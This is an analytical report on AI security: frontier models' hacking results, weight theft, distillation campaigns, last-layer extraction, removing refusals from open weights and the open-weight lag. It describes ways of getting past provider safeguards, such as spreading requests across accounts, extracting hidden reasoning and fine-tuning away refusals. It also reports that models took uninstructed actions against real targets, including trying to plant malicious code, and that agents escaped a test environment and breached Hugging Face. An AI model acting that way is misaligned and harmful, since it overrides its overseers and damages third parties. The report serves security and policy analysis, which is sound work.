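In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Experts had spent five months building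 the network, and AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

Some of the conditions helped the models. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The target was also a simulated company, not an AI developer with special protection for a terabyte of weights. The $168 is therefore the price of one successful intrusion under those conditions, and stealing a leading model would probably cost more.

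Low costs still matter because an attacker can try many times. $10,000 buys 59 attempts at $168 each. If a better-defended network cut the chance of success to 5% per attempt, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Detection therefore limits the number of attempts, as it does at a login page, and cheap AI helps an attacker far more if they can stay unnoticed.

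Models are also getting better at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

AI models that can find zero-days could blur the boundaries between RAND's classes of attacker. RAND based its SL4 requirements partly on the assumption that states have many zero-days that other attackers lack. If a criminal group can find them with AI, the SL3 measures that would have stopped it in 2024 may no longer be enough. Developers can also use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had expanded testing of its security controls because it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra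 model had reached "Critical", the company's highest rating for a model's hacking ability.

AI could also help with other routes to the weights. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, giving them live internet access and removing their usual safeguards. According to rud.is, models took 19 actions against real targets across ten of the runs, without being instructed to. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code accepted into an open-source software project. A similar attack on software that an AI developer uses would fall under RAND's supplier group.

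An attacker who has a capable model's weights does not have to get past a provider's safeguards or monitoring, and could use a stolen model to help steal another.

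## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities by distillation. They send requests through the API, save the answers and train their own model on those answers. The provider can limit, log or block the requests while the attacker is collecting answers. After that, the attacker can train and run the copy without the provider seeing, and banning their accounts doesn't delete the answers they saved.

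### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The distiller starts with a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and collects the teacher's answers. They throw out the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For each answer, it tries to reduce this total:

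loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the student's probability for that token, given the task and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the total, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. The calculation uses only the teacher's text, so the distiller doesn't need the teacher's weights.

The distiller measures what carried over to the student by testing both models on tasks left out of the training set. DeepSeek did this in its January 2025 paper on R1, with its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained the student, a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, on about 800,000 examples. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek had the same Qwen model learn by trial and error instead, it solved 47%.

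Some projects use far fewer answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

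A distiller still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, and the student model does not learn all of the teacher's abilities. Someone who steals the weights gets all of those abilities immediately, without having to train a student.

### Most safeguards stay behind

Classifiers run on the provider's servers, so a distiller never receives them. The distiller does receive the teacher's refusals as text, and a student could learn to refuse from them. But a distiller who wants a capable student has little reason to keep those examples, since a refusal doesn't solve the task. The student's safeguards therefore depend mostly on what its own developer adds.

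In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* called distilled models "unlikely" to keep the original's safeguards. By September, Anthropic was saying without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. It published no test results with either statement. The February wording is more likely to be accurate, because a distilled model would probably learn some refusals if the distiller left them in the training data.

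Dangerous abilities may carry over even if the distiller never asks about anything dangerous. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models could help with biological or hacking tasks even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. It attributes this to the student model learning general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how large the effect is. If the effect is large, a provider can't prevent the transfer by refusing harmful questions.

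Refusals can still protect a specific skill in one model, but a developer may be able to get training data on the same subject from another. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to copy Fable's hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff gave up. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

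### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Its September threat report described further campaigns by seven companies, including those three.

| Company | February disclosure | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
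| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | Not included | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not included | No count given |

The later counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ, so the growth in copying itself is uncertain. Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build their training systems. Zhipu's staff used it to clean up reasoning they had already taken from Claude, and to grade answers from another US company's model.

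Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Some of Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also cites the campaigns in arguing for US limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

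### The US advisory and the replies

The US government made broader accusations in September 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

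The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later models or updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could learn from without evading any API controls.

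Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. Distillation is standard among US developers, who use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and the accused companies allegedly used false identities to get access.

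The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's counts can't settle this, because they measure how much the companies collected and not how much their models improved. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs, but only the companies could do this for their leading models.

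White House official Michael Kratsios wrote in April that as detection improves, foreign developers should have little confidence in models built on such "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could cut off their supply of new answers, but a student model keeps what it has already learned. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying on distillation could leave developers in their own field waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

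### Why copying needs volume

Getting help with one harmful task may take only a dozen requests, as in Brown and colleagues' splitting experiments. Distillation takes thousands or millions of answers, so a query limit makes it more expensive. The campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 690 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had banned every account after 100 exchanges, the distillers would have needed about 165,000 accounts instead of 24,000.

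The answers are cheap to buy. At $10 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $320,000, a small fraction of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Distillers can also save money by sharing subscriptions among many developers, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI.

Copying a model through a high volume of requests leaves signs that providers can detect. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts that target one valuable skill, such as coding, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, though any one of these prompts may look harmless. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce. None of these signs is proof, because an ordinary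 business that sorts customer complaints may also send thousands of near-identical requests.

Distillers can make each account look normal by spreading their requests across many accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The requests also came from real Moonshot customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Per-account limits would do almost nothing against this, so a provider has to link the accounts to one another.

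Some accounts belong to resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Resellers also save and sell exchanges with the model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Someone who buys transcripts doesn't need to send the provider any requests, so the provider can detect the reseller but may never learn who trained on the data.

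Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, since banning them one at a time did not stop the campaigns. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic has also trained classifiers to recognise distillation and can make suspicious users verify their identity. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

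The US agencies also advise providers that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation could then get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies report that some distillers already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures, so this approach may fail against careful distillers.

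The advisory's third recommendation is that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, which could expose campaigns spread across several services. In an April memo, the White House had promised to help with information sharing. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, was "underwhelmed" by the memo's specific actions.

### Extracting one layer of a production model

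Distillation copies what a model does without recovering its weights. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an API could also leak some of the weights.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of activations, a, into a score for every token it could write next:

scores = W × a

W is a grid of weights with one row per token and one column per activation. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of W's columns, so someone who sees enough lists can work out the number of columns and recover W, apart from a choice of coordinates. At the time, some APIs revealed enough about the scores to make this possible.

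For less than $20, the researchers extracted the whole last layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 2 70B, for example, it holds about 262 million of the 70 billion weights, or 0.4%. A thief could not run a model with that layer alone, and the method does not extract the other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped customers from combining two features that together had exposed the scores.

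More recent attempts have targeted the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is valuable for distillation because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of it, but reports that several Chinese developers recovered the full reasoning anyway. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

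With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that come before the model's reasoning. Attackers had often made such changes to expose the reasoning. OpenAI has had a similar problem. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

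### Stealing the know-how

A competitor can also steal the methods behind a model and use them to train its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weight security to "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

Stolen algorithmic improvements can be worth a great deal. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of improvements amount to three halvings, so a developer that stole them from a rival could cut the computing it needs to one-eighth. A training run that would have cost $80 million would then cost $10 million. The thief would still need the data and chips for that run.

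Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because the same idea may exist in code, documents, chat messages and many people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways know-how could leak. The experts they consulted rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee might, for example, accidentally reveal a secret at a conference.

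The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. The researchers set out five levels of protection matching RAND's five classes of attacker. The two lowest are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, divided networks and an insider-threat programme. At the top two, a developer might have to put its researchers in isolated, shielded buildings and restrict their travel, possibly with government help.

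Such rules would slow research, because people who can't discuss their work can't easily build on one another's ideas. RAND suggests that a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. However, stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Developers often keep a tool's code private, to make money from it or to prevent misuse, but still publish a paper about it. In October 2026, the UK's AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from such papers. If agents can do this, restricting access to a tool protects less than its developer might hope.

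*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could build their own versions of three tools: a closed-source program that designs molecules; ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape; and RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. The researchers gave each agent the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The agent then had 12 hours on one graphics chip, without internet access, to write and train its version. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72.

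The researchers scored one function of each tool and calculated:

fidelity = 100% × (score of the agent's version ÷ score of the original)

The table gives each agent's average when it had the full paper.

| Agent | Closed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
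| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools, but none clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high by returning known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost none of its proteins contained a common structural feature that appeared in 98 of 100 proteins from RFdiffusion3. The time limit may explain some of the failures, since RFdiffusion3's training code scored 0% under the same conditions.

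The attempts cost an average of $12.73 for the molecule tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, or about $1,500 in total for the whole set. For comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, an earlier effort to retrain the protein-structure tool AlphaFold2 from scratch.

The high scores don't mean that the agents built complete replacements. For the closed tool, the score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which is only weak evidence that they would be useful. Every agent scored close to 100% on it, even when given only the abstract. On ProteinMPNN, having the full paper raised average fidelity from 84.5% to 92.2%.

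The agents may also have remembered the two open-source tools from their own training. An AI judge found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 at the closed tool. The researchers tried Claude Fable 5, which refused, so a provider's safeguards can obstruct this route too. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people can run without a provider, came within 8 percentage points of the original ProteinMPNN on average.

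The results give some support to the argument by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools. But the agents received the training data, so the test left out the difficult work of collecting it. Developers may therefore gain more from restricting access to dangerous data than from keeping their code secret.

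## What an attacker can do with the weights in hand

Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, logs and bans that depend on the developer's computers. The developer can fix a jailbreak in the next version, but not in copies people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of safeguards as permanent.

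An attacker who has the weights still faces some obstacles. They need hardware to run the model and enough skill to use its answers, and they may have to remove safeguards that the developer trained into the weights. They are also limited by what the model can do. And an attacker who uses the model to break into a company still has to get past that company's defences.

### Removing trained refusals

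An attacker who has a model's weights can easily undo its refusal training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and maintained its performance on benchmarks such as the GPQA science questions. By contrast, the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested made answers much worse.

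Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, some developers try to remove its dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. By comparison, DeepSeek used at least 8,000 times as many examples to distill R1.

Many attackers don't have to do this work at all, because other people have already published altered versions of popular open models.

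As released, several of the strongest open models also have weak safeguards, at least against hacking requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past those refusals by retrying a few times.

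The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model. CAISI found that it would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A model's refusal rate at release is a poor predictor of what an attacker could later do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous it could make the model.

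Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist training data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own training software. They produced one version of the model for biology, which could browse the web, and another for hacking, which they trained on 264 challenges from security competitions.

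They compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed o3 model. They used a version of o3 without refusals to stand in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. For hacking, the only comparison was with the ordinary o3, which refused 0.7% of the time.

| Test | Result for the further-trained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
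| Written questions on biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version scored 0% because it refused |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Four external biology tests | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
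| Simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

The model beat o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. The extra training did little to improve its hacking because the original model had never refused those tasks. It failed hacking tasks because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the further-trained model did not reach "High" capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

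The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did, because their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also relied mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

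A developer that compares its model only with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If ten releases each add a little to what the public can do, each looks acceptable compared with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also judging a model's absolute risk. Their reassuring result applies to one model from 2025, and newer open models can do far more.

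### The cost of running a large model

The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights, and on how many bits the user stores for each:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 500 GB. An RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so 16 cards are barely enough to hold the weights. Specops gave a price of about $5 an hour for a machine with eight such cards, so renting two machines would cost about $10 an hour.

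| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 16 GB | 1 | $0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 | $1.25 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 16 | $10 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | $27.50 |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The memory figures exclude working space, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. For the trillion-parameter model, a third eight-card machine would add 256 GB and bring the rent to $15 an hour, or $10,800 for 30 days of continuous use.

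Gaming cards in separate machines have to exchange data over a network, which slows the model down. Data-centre chips suit the job better. Four Nvidia H200s have 564 GB of memory, but at roughly $32,000 each they would cost about $128,000, not including servers. Renting avoids that expense, but it leaves the attacker's payment details in another company's records.

An attacker who does not mind a hosting company seeing their requests can pay by the token. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models did not all get equally far in these attempts, so a fairer comparison pairs the models and uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2,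 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Harder tasks require more spending on computing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI. The model used about $1,000 of computing for each working exploit against the Firefox browser.

These prices are likely to fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to the $1,000 exploit, the same result would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

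The rate measures the cost of getting a result with the best model available at the time, so it includes gains from switching to newer, more efficient models. Someone who keeps running the same stolen weights benefits only from cheaper chips and better software, so their costs will probably fall more slowly. Defenders can raise the work factor of password hashing as computers improve, but a developer can't make a published model more expensive to run.

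### A lone user, a criminal group and a state

The same weights are more useful to some attackers than to others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that before testing a model, developers describe the attackers they have in mind, covering their technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang considers this most urgent for open-weight models, because a developer that misjudges the attacker can't take the release back.

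Money is the easiest of these to quantify. The budgets below are illustrative, and the running time assumes the $15-an-hour set-up for a trillion-parameter model.

| Attacker | Budget | Running time it buys | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | $1,000 | 67 hours | Skill and subject knowledge |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 9 months | What open models can do, and the victim's defences |
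| State | $10 million | 76 years, or a month on more than 900 set-ups | The victim's defences |

A lone user can download a version of the model that has no refusals and rent the hardware for an evening, so the cost of the model hardly matters. They lack the knowledge to notice when an answer is wrong. In biology, they would also need materials and laboratory skills. OpenAI's further-trained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

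A criminal group can divide the work among specialists and run a model for months. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the underground economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A small team could manage groups of hacking agents through each stage of an intrusion, with no provider reading the traffic. This is a forecast, not a report of something criminals have done.

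A state could afford the seven-figure training that OpenAI simulated, and could apply it to a better model that it had stolen or built. Published weights therefore probably add less to a leading state's abilities than to a criminal group's. But states differ widely in what they can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Those figures count all the chips in a country, most of which its government does not control.

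All of these attackers are offline from the model's developer, so they have no limit on requests to the model, but they may still get only a limited number of attempts on a victim. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts unseen on their own computer. An attack on a live network is still online from the victim's point of view, and hundreds of failures would give the network's owner many chances to notice.

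### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help without safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

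That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best closed models at hacking even then. AISI gives its network tests less weight because it has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

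Kimi K3 came out in the same month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports Kimi K3's results alongside those of GLM-5.2 and the strongest closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full runs completed on The Last Ones, of 10 | Not given | 1 | Up to 7 |
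| Browser flaws for which it gained full control, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, so the result is consistent with AISI's range. Its single completed run came about three months after Mythos Preview's first. An open model can therefore match a closed model's best result well before it can do so reliably, and an attacker who can try many times may need only one such result.

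The testers gave the models initial access to the network, which had no active defenders. They also tested the closed models without the outside safeguards that ordinary customers face.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. The security company Irregular got it to complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier, because both can build complete exploits without human help. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's combined score for hacking ability and puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Both accounts can be right, since a model can gain the same kind of ability as another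 and still be worse at it.

Estimates of the lag in general ability vary even more. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading closed models, while Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

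| Source | Open model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
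| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so a short lag on a public benchmark may overstate what an open model can do on unfamiliar work.

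The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it drops when a strong open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3. These figures count from the closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the same ability privately before then. Someone who steals an unreleased model doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up.

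If the lag for hacking stays between 4 and 7 months, open models will match the closed models of December 2026 between April and July 2027. AISI cautions against reading its figures as a forecast. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured, and its July results did not show whether open models would repeat them as quickly. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 suggests the lag has not shrunk further, although the two teams used different tests.

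### Known misuse of open models

The best-documented harm involves images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also cite analyses that found many open-weight models that people had altered to carry out harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

Far less is known about the criminal use of open language models than about misuse through APIs, because no provider has logs of what people do with a private copy. A count of published cases would therefore overstate the share of misuse that happens through APIs.

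An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, shows how hard attribution can be. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the agent used a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. The Next Web later called the incident "OpenAI's breach", and other press reports traced it to agents running on OpenAI's closed models that had escaped from a test environment.

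### Open models in defence

The same incident is one of the clearest arguments for letting people run capable models privately. Hugging Face needed to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events, and it first tried leading models through commercial APIs. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

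The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The model helped staff reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had accessed and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours work that usually takes days. The stolen credentials and the attacker's data also never left the company's systems, which would have been a reason to use a private model even if the hosted ones had handled the requests.

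Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident happens. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Programmes for vetted security professionals could solve part of the problem, but a company has to join in advance, and its data would still go to a provider.

Open models have other advantages for defenders. They are often cheaper to run, and a provider can't change or withdraw them once a security team depends on them. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it first gave the model only to trusted partners and launched a service that uses it to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Some safety research also requires access to weights.

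People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Zhang similarly argues that an attacker needs one success while a defender has to cover every weakness, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

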